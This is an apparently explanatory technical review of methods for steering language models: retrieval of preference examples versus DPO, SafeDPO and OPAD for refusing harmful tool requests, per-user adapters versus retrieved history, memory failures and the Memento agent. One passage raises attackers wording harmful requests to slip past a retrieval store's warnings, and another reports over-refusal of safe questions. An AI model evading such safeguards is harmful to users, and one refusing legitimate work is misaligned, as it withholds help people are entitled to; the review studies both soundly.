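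An average refusal rate can make a tool-using model look safer than it is, because one completed tool call may be enough to do the damage. In the 2025 preprint, Halloran also counted how many requests a model refused all ten times. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 23.8% of requests with no added method, about 34% after DPO and 73.4% with retrieval. With both, it reached 79.8%, so the model still complied at least once with about one request in five, even though it refused 97% of the time on average. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B refused 64.3% of the time with retrieval, but refused only 19.3% of requests all ten times. If each answer had independently had a 64.3% chance of being a refusal, that figure would have been about 1%, so the model refuses some requests reliably, while its answers to many others vary between tries.

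This stricter count also shows that retrieval doesn't always beat training. Four of the preprint's eight models refused more consistently after DPO than with retrieval. All four were versions of two small models, which have 1 and 3 billion weights.

### Did preference training get a fair chance?

Giving both methods the same pairs removes the most obvious source of unfairness in the comparison. Halloran also checked whether a different training set-up would have helped DPO. Of the ten versions of the DPO loss tested on Llama-3.2-1B, the standard one gave the highest refusal rate, 31.4%. Training the 14-billion-weight model for 90 passes through the data instead of 15 made little difference.

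These checks did not cover the step size, which sets how much each update changes the weights. The DPO runs used a form of LoRA with a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of what Halloran used with LoRA for a different kind of training in the 2025 preprint. A larger step, or full fine-tuning, might have improved DPO's result.

On the other hand, the training loss levelled off early, so the models did learn to order the training pairs. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment-Aware Decoding* that the best model under the DPO objective rescales the reference model's probabilities, so an answer the reference model strongly favours can stay the most likely one even when its reward is lower. This may explain why learning to order the pairs wasn't enough. For example, suppose the reference model complies 99 times as often as it refuses, and the reward advantage of refusing,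 divided by β, is 3. Training then multiplies the odds of refusal by e³, or about 20, and the model still complies about five times as often as it refuses.

The choice of dispreferred responses may have been another problem. In the harmful pairs, the dispreferred responses were tool calls, but the models in the published examples often complied in friendly prose first. DPO could make the tool calls less likely without making that prose less likely. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, began its answer to one request with "I'd be happy to help" both before and after DPO.

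The SafeDPO comparison has a more specific weakness. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is designed for data in which people sometimes prefer an unsafe answer because it is more helpful. It changes DPO in two ways.

- It reorders the data. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other one is safe, it swaps them. If both are unsafe, it drops the pair.
- It subtracts a margin Δ inside the loss whenever the preferred answer is safe and the dispreferred one is not, which pushes the model to separate the two more widely.

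The loss for such a pair is −log σ(d − Δ), where d is the difference between the two β terms in the DPO loss.

In tests by Kim and colleagues, most of SafeDPO's safety gain came from reordering the preference pairs. The share of safe answers was high even with the margin Δ set to zero, and adding the margin to ordinary versions of DPO did not reach the same level. In the pairs used for tool requests, however, the preferred response is always safe, so SafeDPO has no pairs to swap or drop. That leaves only the margin, which applies only to the harmful pairs. SafeDPO's score of 47% or less is therefore weak evidence of how well it works on the data it was designed for.

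### General preferences on models tuned with RLHF

Refusing harmful tool requests is a narrow objective, so Halloran also tried RAG-Pref on ordinary conversation. The base model was a Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights that had undergone supervised fine-tuning. Four further versions were trained on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, each with a different method, namely DPO, RLHF with the PPO algorithm, and the newer SimPO and RTO. The retrieval stores held the preferred and dispreferred answers from the same dataset. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates, in per cent, are adjusted for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

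| Training | AlpacaEval 2: no retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | RAG-Pref | MT-Bench: no retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | RAG-Pref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 14.2 | 13.3 | 14.5 | 5.74 | 5.97 | 6.01 |
| DPO | 14.5 | 21.8 | 24.8 | 6.00 | 6.12 | 6.19 |
| PPO (RLHF) | 18.3 | 27.8 | 28.6 | 6.22 | 6.45 | 6.49 |
| SimPO | 16.9 | 19.7 | 23.2 | 5.84 | 5.74 | 5.84 |
| RTO | 36.2 | 36.6 | 37.5 | 6.54 | 6.75 | 6.83 |

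RAG-Pref raised every score except the SimPO model's MT-Bench score, which stayed the same. Most of the gain came from ordinary retrieval of preferred answers. On AlpacaEval 2, the average over the five models rose from 20.0 without retrieval to 23.8 with preferred answers only, and to 25.7 with both preferred and dispreferred answers.

These scores also let us compare retrieving preference data with training on it. The supervised model with RAG-Pref scored 14.5 and 6.01, almost exactly what the DPO model scored without retrieval. Without retrieval, the RLHF model scored higher, at 18.3 and 6.22, and the RTO model much higher. So although retrieval clearly beat preference training on harmful tool requests, it only matched the weaker training methods on general conversation. One likely reason is that nearly all the model needs to know about a harmful request is that it should refuse, and it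 can infer this from a similar stored request, whereas a good answer to one general question helps much less with another.

Adding retrieval to the RLHF model raised its AlpacaEval 2 score by ten points. A developer who already has such a model may therefore benefit from retrieving the data it was trained on.

### OPAD: changing the token probabilities

Halloran's main rival among methods that need no training was OPAD, short for On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding. Decoding is the step in which software turns a model's next-token probabilities into text. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, start from a written principle, such as an instruction to be harmless. For every token, they run the frozen model once with the principle in the context and once without it. They then strengthen whatever difference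 the principle made. Leaving out a term for the previous token, the new probability of a token is proportional to

p(with principle) × [p(with principle) / p(without principle)]^(1/β)

Suppose the first token begins either a refusal or a compliant answer, and the principle raises the probability of refusal from 0.2 to 0.4. With β at 1, refusal gets a weight of 0.4 × (0.4/0.2) = 0.8 and compliance gets 0.6 × (0.6/0.8) = 0.45. After rescaling, the probability of refusal is 0.64. No weighted average of 0.2 and 0.4 could be that high, so OPAD can exceed the bound on a retriever that supplies one text at a time. But it amplifies all the principle's effects, including unwanted ones.

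OPAD raised Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate from 15% to 59%, far more than retrieval did. That makes sense for a small model that responds to added text in the right direction but too weakly. On the three larger models it worked with, OPAD alone reached only 41% to 44%, and it lowered the refusal rate of the SafeDPO version of Llama-3.1-8B from 45% to 37%. Halloran could not get OPAD to work with Gemma.

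In Halloran's tests of general conversation, OPAD cut the RLHF model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 18.3 to 10.2 and the RTO model's from 36.2 to 10.7. It did better in earlier tests by Zhu and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, which had also been through RLHF. Compared with plain prompting on general helpfulness and harmlessness, OPAD won 16.5% of cases, lost 13.3% and tied the rest. When the model had to adopt a role suited to a field such as literature or business, OPAD won 72.5% and lost 12.0%.

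The two sets of tests used different prompts and judges, and OPAD is also sensitive to its settings. In one comparison by Zhu and colleagues, it won 57% and lost 19% with β at 1, but won 39% and lost 49% with β at 0.5. The drop on AlpacaEval 2 may therefore come partly from an unsuitable principle or β. The refusal comparison was also uneven, because OPAD worked from a general instruction while RAG-Pref used examples close to the request.

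*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) divides such methods into those that add text to the context, those that adjust decoding and those that correct an answer afterwards. It puts OPAD's approach in the second group. Like OPAD, many decoding-time methods reweight token probabilities, but they get the weights from another model. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) trains a small guidance model on preferences and uses it to shift the probabilities of a large frozen one. Berdoz and colleagues compare a DPO-trained model with its reference model. Among the tokens that are plausible under the trained model, they choose the one whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor. Their method needs a DPO-trained model but no further training. All of these methods need the model's token probabilities, so unlike RAG-Pref, they can't run through an interface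 that only takes and returns text.

### Preparation and running time

Halloran timed the three methods on the 14-billion-weight model, using one graphics processor and the 115 harmful test requests.

| Method | Preparation | Test run | Memory per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13.3 hours | 1.4 hours | 1.3 GB |
| RAG-Pref | about 6 seconds | 1.8 hours | 1.7 GB |
| OPAD | none | 5.4 hours | 7.2 GB |

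Retrieval saves almost all of the preparation time, but the longer prompts slow every answer. At 0.4 extra hours per test run, RAG-Pref's total time would overtake DPO's after about 33 runs of this size. A heavily used system would reach that point quickly, so the saving matters most when the pairs change often or the model handles few requests. OPAD took nearly four times as long as the DPO-trained model to answer. Zhu and colleagues had measured about twice the time of normal generation, as one would expect from running the model twice per token.

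### The missing test for over-refusal

The 2026 experiment does not report how often models refuse benign tool requests. Without that rate, we can't tell whether RAG-Pref makes models more discerning or merely more cautious, since a model that refuses everything would score 100% on the harmful test requests. Halloran uses AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench to check that the method leaves models helpful, but the stores in those tests held UltraFeedback answers, so the results don't show whether a store full of harmful tool requests makes a model refuse legitimate ones.

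The 2025 preprint also tests 171 benign tool requests, and every model accepted nearly all of them under every method. This is somewhat reassuring, but Halloran chose the refusal classifier partly because it counted the answers to these requests as acceptances. A second classifier checked cases where the first found that a model had refused a benign request all ten times, but it did not check acceptances. Both choices made high measured acceptance more likely.

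The benign requests were also easy. Claude wrote them as useful examples of each tool, and the store held 1,035 more like them. A harder test would use legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones, such as an administrator's request to change who can open a file.

Kim and colleagues ran a comparable test on SafeDPO with XSTest, a benchmark that includes 250 safe questions with dangerous-sounding wording, such as how to kill someone in a video game. SafeDPO gave no unsafe answers to the benchmark's harmful questions, but it fully or partly refused 12.4% of the safe ones. The other methods they compared refused between 0% and 4%. The published tests don't show whether RAG-Pref would do better or worse than SafeDPO.

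### What the theorem proves

Halloran gives a theorem to account for the benefit of dispreferred examples. It uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another on average. Let X be the query, Y the model's answer, Z⁺ the retrieved preferred examples and Z⁻ the dispreferred ones. Then

I(Y; Z⁺, Z⁻ | X) = I(Y; Z⁺ | X) + I(Y; Z⁻ | X, Z⁺)

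The last term is the information that the dispreferred examples add, which Halloran calls contrastive information. Mutual information is never negative, so the theorem only has to show that this term isn't zero. To do this, it assumes that preferred and dispreferred examples come from different distributions and that the model's output changes when it reads the dispreferred ones. The second assumption is already very close to the conclusion.

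A positive value also doesn't mean that the change is an improvement. Suppose the retriever picks one of two dispreferred examples with equal probability, and the model refuses with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The examples carry about 0.53 bits of information about whether the model refuses, but the overall refusal rate is 50%, which may be no better than before.

The proof also assumes that the model's output without dispreferred examples is the average of its outputs over all the dispreferred examples it might have read. A real language model need not behave that way, just as the refund agent's responses to two cases read separately did not determine its response to both together. The same problem affects a second theorem, which concludes that retrieval cannot make the model's output more uncertain, although an extra example can confuse a model.

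Halloran also estimated how much the dispreferred examples contributed on the two conversation benchmarks, by measuring how far retrieved examples moved the model's token probabilities from their values without retrieval. Dispreferred examples accounted for only 0.07% to 0.68% of the total shift, though their share was positive for all five models on both benchmarks. Halloran attributes the small share to UltraFeedback, where the preferred and dispreferred answers are often similar in meaning. There is no such estimate for the harmful tool requests, where the method had its largest effect.

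The direct comparison of refusal rates is the better evidence for including dispreferred examples. Averaged over all the models and their trained versions, RAG-Pref produced 2.8 times the refusal rate of ordinary retrieval, which even lowered refusals in some models. In the 2025 preprint, ordinary retrieval drew only on benign examples, so such a large difference from adding harmful ones marked "avoid" is unsurprising. A comparison with a fixed prompt containing a few harmful examples and refusals, like the one URIAL uses, is still needed to tell how much of the gain depends on finding examples similar to each request.

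### Attackers who know the store

The 115 test requests came from the same catalogue, model and procedure as the 1,035 in the store. The store is therefore matched, and the results show how well the method handles new requests of a familiar kind. DPO had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair in this respect. But the results don't show how well either method would handle other tools, such as databases or cloud services, or requests written in another style.

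An attacker who knew the contents of the store could also try to avoid the familiar style, wording a harmful request so that the retriever missed the relevant warnings. Halloran did not test this and lists it as future work. The developer could add a successful attack to the store within seconds, but only after somebody had noticed it.

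## Fitting a model to one user with retrieved history or per-user fine-tuning

All users share the objective of refusing harmful tool requests, so one trained model can serve everyone, but preferences differ from person to person. To fit them by training, a developer needs separate weights for each user, usually a set of LoRA matrices, called an adapter, on top of a shared model. With retrieval, all users share one unchanged model and each has a separate store.

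### The LaMP benchmark

*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used benchmark for this problem. In three of its seven tasks, the model must predict a user's choice: which of two papers a researcher will cite, which of 15 tags a person will give a film, or how many stars a reviewer will give a product. In the other four, it must write news headlines, research paper titles, email subject lines or paraphrased tweets as the user would.

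Each user has a profile of past data. In the email-subject task, this is the user's earlier emails and the subject lines they wrote. The benchmark can test on new users or on the latest items from users whose older items form the profile. A comparison with per-user training needs the second version, because the adapter has to learn from the same person's past.

LaMP scores the writing tasks with ROUGE, which measures how many words the model's text shares with what the user wrote. This is a rough measure of preference, since a user might have been just as happy with a different headline.

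### Retrieval against one adapter per user

Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, ran both methods on FlanT5-XXL, which has 11 billion weights. For retrieval, they put four items from the user's profile in the context. They also trained adapters of four sizes on each user's profile. The table gives one score per task, using the best adapter size for that task.

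| Task (score) | Items per user | No personal data | BM25 retrieval | Best retrieval | Adapter | Adapter + best retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (accuracy) | 84 | 0.502 | 0.626 | 0.672 | 0.506 | 0.671 |
| Film tags (accuracy) | 87 | 0.359 | 0.387 | 0.430 | 0.360 | 0.431 |
| Product ratings (error, lower is better) | 185 | 0.308 | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.301 | 0.259 |
| News headlines (ROUGE-1) | 205 | 0.176 | 0.186 | 0.203 | 0.178 | 0.204 |
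| Paper titles (ROUGE-1) | 88 | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.480 | 0.478 | 0.481 |
| Email subjects (ROUGE-1) | 56 | 0.335 | 0.412 | 0.433 | 0.343 | 0.437 |
| Tweets (ROUGE-1) | 16 | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.461 | 0.449 | 0.460 |

Salemi and Zamani report average gains over the unpersonalised model of 14.92% for retrieval, 1.07% for adapters and 15.98% for both together. The retrieval figure is from the "best retrieval" column, where a selector chooses a retriever for each input. That selector comes from *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani), which uses feedback from the language model to optimise retrieval, so the retrieval method also involves some training.

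Simpler retrievers gained about half as much. Averaging the published scores in the same way gives a gain of 8.1% for BM25, a word-matching formula, and 7.3% for taking the user's four newest items. These gains are far larger than those from adapters, but most of the improvement comes from the citation and email-subject tasks. On the other five tasks, BM25 gained 3.3% on average and adapters gained 0.9%.

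The profiles for the citation and tweet tasks contain no examples of the task itself, so the adapters were trained on something else, such as writing an abstract from a paper's title. This put them at a disadvantage on those two tasks, but they also gained little on tasks where the training matched the test.

Salemi, Mysore and colleagues had tested how much of retrieval's gain is personal, using a smaller FlanT5 model fine-tuned for each task. On email subjects for new users, it scored 0.379 with no retrieved item, 0.473 with a random item from anybody's profile, 0.486 with a random item from the user's own profile and 0.586 with the user's most similar email. Nearly half of the gain came from including any example at all. The comparison with adapters has no such control, so part of retrieval's lead may come from showing the model what a subject line looks like.

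### Why a few dozen examples favour retrieval

The average email profile holds 56 emails, from which fine-tuning has to learn habits that carry over to emails the user has not written yet. The smallest adapter has about 14 million trainable parameters, and Salemi and Zamani's settings amount to roughly 200 updates on those 56 emails. Retrieval is easier because FlanT5 can already write a subject line, and a few similar emails show it how this user would write one. In the earlier comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning needed thousands of examples to match a short prompt, far more than a typical LaMP user has.

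Salemi and Zamani also checked how profile size related to whether each user's results improved or worsened. With adapters, improvement was more common among users with larger profiles in five of the seven tasks. With retrieval, it was less common among these users overall, perhaps because the right items are harder to find in a larger profile. These correlations don't measure how much results improved or identify a profile size at which adapters overtake retrieval.

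How similar a user's past items are may matter more than how many there are. *Fast and Accurate* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) grouped users by how tightly their past items cluster in embedding space. On film tags and paper titles, adapters did clearly worse than retrieval for users with scattered histories, and combining the two did worse than retrieval alone. For users with concentrated histories, adapters did about as well as retrieval. This makes sense if an adapter learns one dominant habit well and rare ones badly. The paper therefore trains each adapter on the dense core of a user's history and uses retrieval only for queries that fall outside it.

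The type of preference also matters. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) tested style and facts separately on Qwen3-4B, a small model. For 50 amateur story writers, per-user adapters made each writer's next words about 60% more probable per token, while retrieval made them about 6% more probable. This fits the idea that style appears in everything a person writes, so even a modest history contains many examples of it. However, the adapters' advantage disappeared on Llama-3.1-8B.

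To test memory for facts, Deng asked about things that invented users had or had not mentioned, such as a peanut allergy, and instructed both methods to say when something had never come up. Retrieval did so correctly for 99.0% of the absent facts, and the adapter for 53.3%. But retrieval recovered only 35.3% of the facts that were in the history, compared with 70.7% for the adapter. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, overall accuracy is 67% for retrieval and 62% for the adapter, so much of retrieval's apparent strength comes from how often it answers "no".

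Training on one person's data can also damage the model. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) notes that continued training on a narrow body of text, without general data mixed in, is known to weaken a model's general abilities, including instruction following. Deng saw something like this on LaMP's product ratings. The adapters scored 31.5%, while always guessing the most common rating would have scored 59.5%, and about a fifth of the answers were not whole numbers from 1 to 5. Restricting the output to those five digits raised accuracy to 100%. Deng concludes that the adapters had learned to predict the ratings but had lost the ability to answer in the right format, though a perfect score at predicting people's ratings is surprising enough to need checking.

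### Privacy, deletion and cost

Salemi and Zamani count a method as private if one user's data never influences another user's answers. Keeping a separate store or adapter for each user meets that standard, while training one adapter on many users would not. The standard is narrow, though, because it doesn't cover privacy from the company that runs the model. Retrieval sends personal text to the model with every query, including to a company's server if the model runs there. To avoid this, *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) explores having the server produce drafts that the user's own device modifies using retrieved text.

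Tan, Zeng and colleagues argue in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* for one adapter per user, partly because users could then own their personalised model. An adapter can still leak what it learned. *Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* used an attack that extracts training data from fine-tuned models. Adapters and similar methods carried lower risk than ordinary fine-tuning, but some design choices unexpectedly increased memorisation.

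To forget a user entirely, a developer can delete the user's retrieval store or adapter. Removing a single email is easy only with retrieval, because the developer would have to retrain an adapter without it. A changed preference also requires retraining the adapter, as *FleetPilot* (2026) points out, but is easy to update with retrieval.

Salemi and Zamani trained 37,560 adapters, and their experiments used over 10,000 hours of GPU time, or roughly a quarter of an hour per adapter. The smallest adapter takes up 55 megabytes, so adapters for a million users would take up 55 terabytes. Retrieval avoids this training and storage, but in Yang and colleagues' tests, adding four retrieved items to the context more than doubled the response time.

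### Do models keep following a stated preference?

LaMP tests whether a model can imitate a user's past choices. People also state preferences outright and expect an assistant to remember them. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a benchmark that tests this. It has 1,000 pairs, each made up of a preference and a later request, and each preference comes in one explicit and two implicit forms. For example, a user says they don't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans, where a generic answer would probably recommend jazz clubs. The benchmark inserts up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation between the two messages.

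The table gives the percentage of answers that followed an explicit preference about restaurants. The reminder is one sentence, placed before the model answers, that tells it to consider the user's earlier preferences. A turn is one message from the user and the reply to it.

| Model | 10 turns: no help | 10 turns: reminder | 300 turns: no help | 300 turns: reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 45 | 2 | 2 |
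| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 91 | 9 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 50 | 98 | 14 | 98 |

At 10 turns, or about 3,000 tokens, the conversation fit easily in all three models' context windows. Adding a reminder that did not restate the preference raised Gemini's score from 7% to 91%, so Gemini could find and apply the preference but rarely did so unprompted. At 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, but o1-preview, which reasons before answering, still reached 98%.

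Retrieval puts the five most similar earlier exchanges next to the request. It was the best method for most of the six other models from the same period, though the reminder did as well or better for Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral. In a multiple-choice version with about 3,000 tokens of conversation, the six models scored 42% to 74% without help and 80% to 97% with retrieval. Accuracy with retrieval still fell as conversations grew longer.

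Zhao, Hong and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 80% of the topics and tested it on the rest. Mistral wrote the training answers when prompted with the reminder and with the preference directly before the request. After training, the model followed preferences on unseen topics better than the original model did with retrieval. Training with 10 unrelated turns between the preference and the request also helped in conversations of 70 turns.

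This is consistent with the LaMP result because the training had a different purpose. A LaMP adapter stores one person's history in the weights. The fine-tuned Mistral learned to use whatever preference the conversation contains, and it still needed that preference in its context. One such model can serve every user, so the developer doesn't need a separate adapter for each person and can still combine the model with retrieval.

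### Newer models

Newer models do better, but the same weaknesses remain. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and five other models on 1,300 preferences of invented users. GPT-5 and its smaller version were clearly the best at following preferences in free-form answers. Their scores still fell when the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens and when users only hinted at a preference. At 142,000 tokens, a reminder, worked examples and retrieval helped the two GPT-5 models about equally. At 247,000 tokens, retrieval helped most. A reminder is therefore the simpler choice until the history becomes too long for the model to search by itself.

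*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tests both whether a model can recall a user's preference and whether it acts on it. One question asks for the preference directly ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"), and another gives a situation where it matters, such as planning a spring picnic. With the entire history in its context, Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled 99.3% of the preferences that users had stated outright, but it acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. Across the systems tested, health preferences had the lowest rate of use.

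### One preference, two ways to fail

An example from Feng and colleagues helps distinguish the failures. A user asks an assistant to polish an email that mentions a peanut allergy. In a later session, the user asks for a Thai dish without mentioning the allergy, and the assistant suggests pad thai with crushed peanuts.

First, the retriever may have missed the email. Suppose it returns the three items most similar to the request, and three old chats about curry and restaurants score 0.62, 0.58 and 0.55. The email is mostly about work and scores 0.34, so the model never reads about the allergy. *MemTrace* (2026) describes real failures of this kind in systems that search with the raw question. Broad memories on the same topic outrank the specific one that matters. In one case, the store recorded that a man called Calvin had just bought a Ferrari, but the retriever returned only vague memories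 about vehicles and about Calvin.

The second possibility is that the retriever found the email and the model ignored the allergy. The reply looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Suppose the retriever finds the email with probability 0.6, the model respects the allergy with probability 0.8 after reading it, and the dish happens to be safe with probability 0.3 otherwise. The chance of a safe answer is

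0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

A perfect retriever would raise it to 0.80. A model that always followed the retrieved text would raise it only to 0.72, because the retriever would still miss the email 40% of the time.

A developer can tell the failures apart by adding the missing text to the context by hand. Feng and colleagues did this for 722 cases where the memory system Mem0, running on GPT-4o-mini, could recall a preference but did not act on it. They first supplied the original conversation and, if that failed, a plain statement of the preference.

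| How the user expressed the preference | Fixed by the conversation (retrieval failure) | Fixed only by the plain statement | Fixed by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Mentioned in passing | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Only implied by behaviour | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |

All of these preferences were in the store, and the system could produce them when asked directly. When a preference had been stated outright, the retriever was the largest single problem, because a request for picnic ideas resembles a note about hay fever much less than a question about allergies does. When a preference had been mentioned in passing, like the peanut allergy, the model usually failed to pick it out of the surrounding conversation. Storing "this user has a peanut allergy" instead of the email would help. GPT-4o-mini is a small 2024 model, so a stronger one would probably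 have a different mix of failures.

Retrieving more memories doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can also apply preferences where they don't belong. When *PersistBench* (2026) raised the minimum similarity for including a memory from 0 to 0.6, cases where a memory from one part of the user's life intruded on an unrelated answer fell from 50% to 0%. But failures on requests where a memory would have helped rose from 20% to 97%. For something as serious as an allergy, a developer might do better to skip the search and include the fact in every context.

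Even then, the model has to determine when a preference applies. Someone who loves very spicy food may want it when ordering for themselves but not for a toddler. *PairPref* (2026) tests pairs of situations like these with 16 stored memories in the context. Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 used the preference 76% to 79% of the time when it applied, and 18% to 23% of the time when the situation ruled it out. A separate relevance check rated the preference as relevant to both situations in 98.6% of the pairs, so filtering memories by topic would not have prevented these mistakes.

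## Memento: learning which past cases to retrieve

Most of the retrievers described so far pick the items most similar to the query, whether or not those items help. An agent that finds out whether its attempts succeeded can use those results to retrieve the cases that tend to lead to successful plans more often. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts toward those that earn reward, can teach the retriever to do this without changing the language model. The algorithm needs only a record of which case the retriever picked and whether the attempt succeeded, so it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

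Memento, Zhou and colleagues' agent, applies this to "deep research" questions, which take many steps of searching the web, reading files and combining the information.

### Retrieve, reuse, evaluate, retain

Memento divides the work between two frozen language models. The planner, GPT-4.1, breaks a question into subtasks. The executor, o4-mini in most tests, carries them out with tools such as a search engine, a web crawler and a place to run code. Only the planner reads past cases. Each case contains an earlier task, its plan, and a reward of 1 if the plan led to a correct answer or 0 if it didn't. Each new task goes through four steps.

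1. **Retrieve.** The retriever picks K cases from the store.
2. **Reuse.** The planner reads them along with the new task and writes a plan. The executor works through it, and the planner revises the plan if the results fall short.
3. **Evaluate.** The system receives a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer. On a benchmark the answer key can supply this, but an agent in real use needs some other judge.
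4. **Retain.** The system adds the task, the plan and the reward to the store as a new case. It keeps failures as well as successes, so that the planner can also see what not to do.

With K at 1, this is the agent that the mixture formula describes, with μ as the retriever's probabilities.

### The optimal retrieval rule

Suppose the retriever knew the value of every case. Zhou and colleagues write this value as Q(s, M, c). It is the total reward the agent can expect if the retriever picks case c in situation s, when the store is M. The obvious rule would be to pick the case with the highest value every time. But early estimates of the values are unreliable, and a retriever that always picks its current favourite never finds out whether another case is better. So the objective also rewards variety:

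average of [reward + α × entropy of μ]

Entropy measures how evenly μ spreads its probability over the cases, and α sets how much that counts. For a given situation, the retriever has to choose the probabilities μ(c) that maximise

Σ μ(c) Q(c) − α Σ μ(c) log μ(c)

while adding up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each μ(c) to zero makes log μ(c) equal to Q(c)/α plus a constant that is the same for all cases. The best rule is therefore

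μ*(c | s, M) = exp(Q(s, M, c)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, M, c′)/α), summed over all cases c′ in M

This is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. It is also the formula for RLHF's best model, with α in place of β and a reference that treats all options as equally likely. Memento thus applies the mathematics of preference training to choosing text rather than answers.

To illustrate the rule, suppose the new question is which of two film directors was born first. The store holds three cases, whose values are invented for this example.

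| Case | Similarity to the question | Value Q | Probability with α = 1 | Probability with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a question about one of these directors; the plan was a single broad search | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| B: which of two composers was older; the plan looked up each birth date separately | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| C: which of two universities is older; the plan had the same structure as in B | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.12 |

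A retriever that goes by similarity picks case A, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.3. With α at 0.1, the softmax rule picks case B most of the time, and the chance of success is 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.3, or about 0.77. Always picking B would give 0.80, so the agent gives up about three percentage points to keep testing the alternatives. With α at 1, the chance of success drops to 0.61.

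A case's value is different from its stored reward. A failed plan can have a high value if reading about the failure keeps the planner from repeating it. The value can also be low for a plan that succeeded, if it misleads the planner on a different question.

### The version that Memento uses

In practice, the system has to estimate these values. When a task involves several retrievals in a row, the value of the first depends on what happens later. The usual method, temporal-difference learning, moves each estimate toward the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next situation. This is hard to do from scratch when every situation is a long text, so Zhou and colleagues estimate a case's value in a new situation by averaging its results in earlier situations, weighted by how similar they were to the new one. For example, if a case led to a value of 1 in a situation with similarity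 0.9 and a value of 0 in one with similarity 0.3, the estimate is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. Training then adjusts the measure of similarity.

The agent in the experiments uses something simpler still. It treats each task as a single choice of cases followed by a single reward, so there is no later situation to take into account. Learning the value then amounts to predicting success. A small network with two layers takes embeddings of the task and a case, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The training loss for one attempt with reward r is

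−r log Q(s, c) − (1 − r) log(1 − Q(s, c))

If the network predicts 0.8, the loss is 0.22 when the attempt succeeds and 1.61 when it fails. After a failure, training lowers the network's prediction for similar pairs of task and case. Every finished task adds a case to the store and gives the network more training data.

At run time, the retriever takes the K cases with the highest predicted values instead of sampling from the softmax. Zhou and colleagues did this to make the choice less random and easier to interpret. However, because only the ranking of the cases matters, α no longer has any effect, and the exploration it was meant to provide is lost. Another problem is that when the planner reads four cases and the task succeeds, all four get the same reward, even if three of them made no difference.

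Treating a task as a single choice works for answering questions but not for every task. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) points out that in a board game the useful unit of experience is one move, the reward arrives only at the end, and an opponent responds in between. A memory for such games has to divide the final result among the moves that led to it.

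### What Memento scored

The main test combines seven datasets of factual questions, with 512 questions from each of six and 125 from the seventh. It is named after DeepResearcher, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to search the web. Memento scored 66.6 on F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. DeepResearcher, the highest-scoring trained model in the comparison, scored 51.8. When GPT-4o-mini judged whether answers matched the reference in meaning, Memento scored 80.4 and DeepResearcher 60.5.

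Zhou and colleagues also filled the store with cases from four of the datasets and tested on the other three, whose questions differ in style and in the information they need. The cases still raised the scores by 4.7 to 9.6 points.

The planner needs very few cases. F1 averaged 59.9 with no cases, 63.6 with one, a peak of 64.5 with four, and 63.9 with 16 or 32. Most of the gain came from the first case, and every setting from one to 32 was within a point of the others. On other tasks, adding more examples to the prompt often keeps improving a model's results. Planning may be different because one good example already shows how to break up a question.

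GAIA is a harder test, with questions that can take up to 50 steps and a mixture of tools. Using o3 as the executor, Memento solved 87.88% of the validation questions within three attempts, the highest score on the public leaderboard in June 2025. The store started empty, and the system filled it during three passes over the same questions. By the third pass, the planner could look up its own earlier plans for the same question, each marked as a success or a failure, so the score doesn't show how well the agent handles new questions. On a single attempt, the same pair of models solved 70.91%. The separate GAIA test set is a better guide to performance on new questions. Memento solved 79.40% of it using the store from the validation questions, and came fourth.

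The GAIA score also depends heavily on the planner. It fell to 63.03% on a single attempt when o3 replaced GPT-4.1. Zhou and colleagues found that o3 often skipped the plan and answered directly, or wrote plans so long that they misled the executor.

### Does it beat trained systems?

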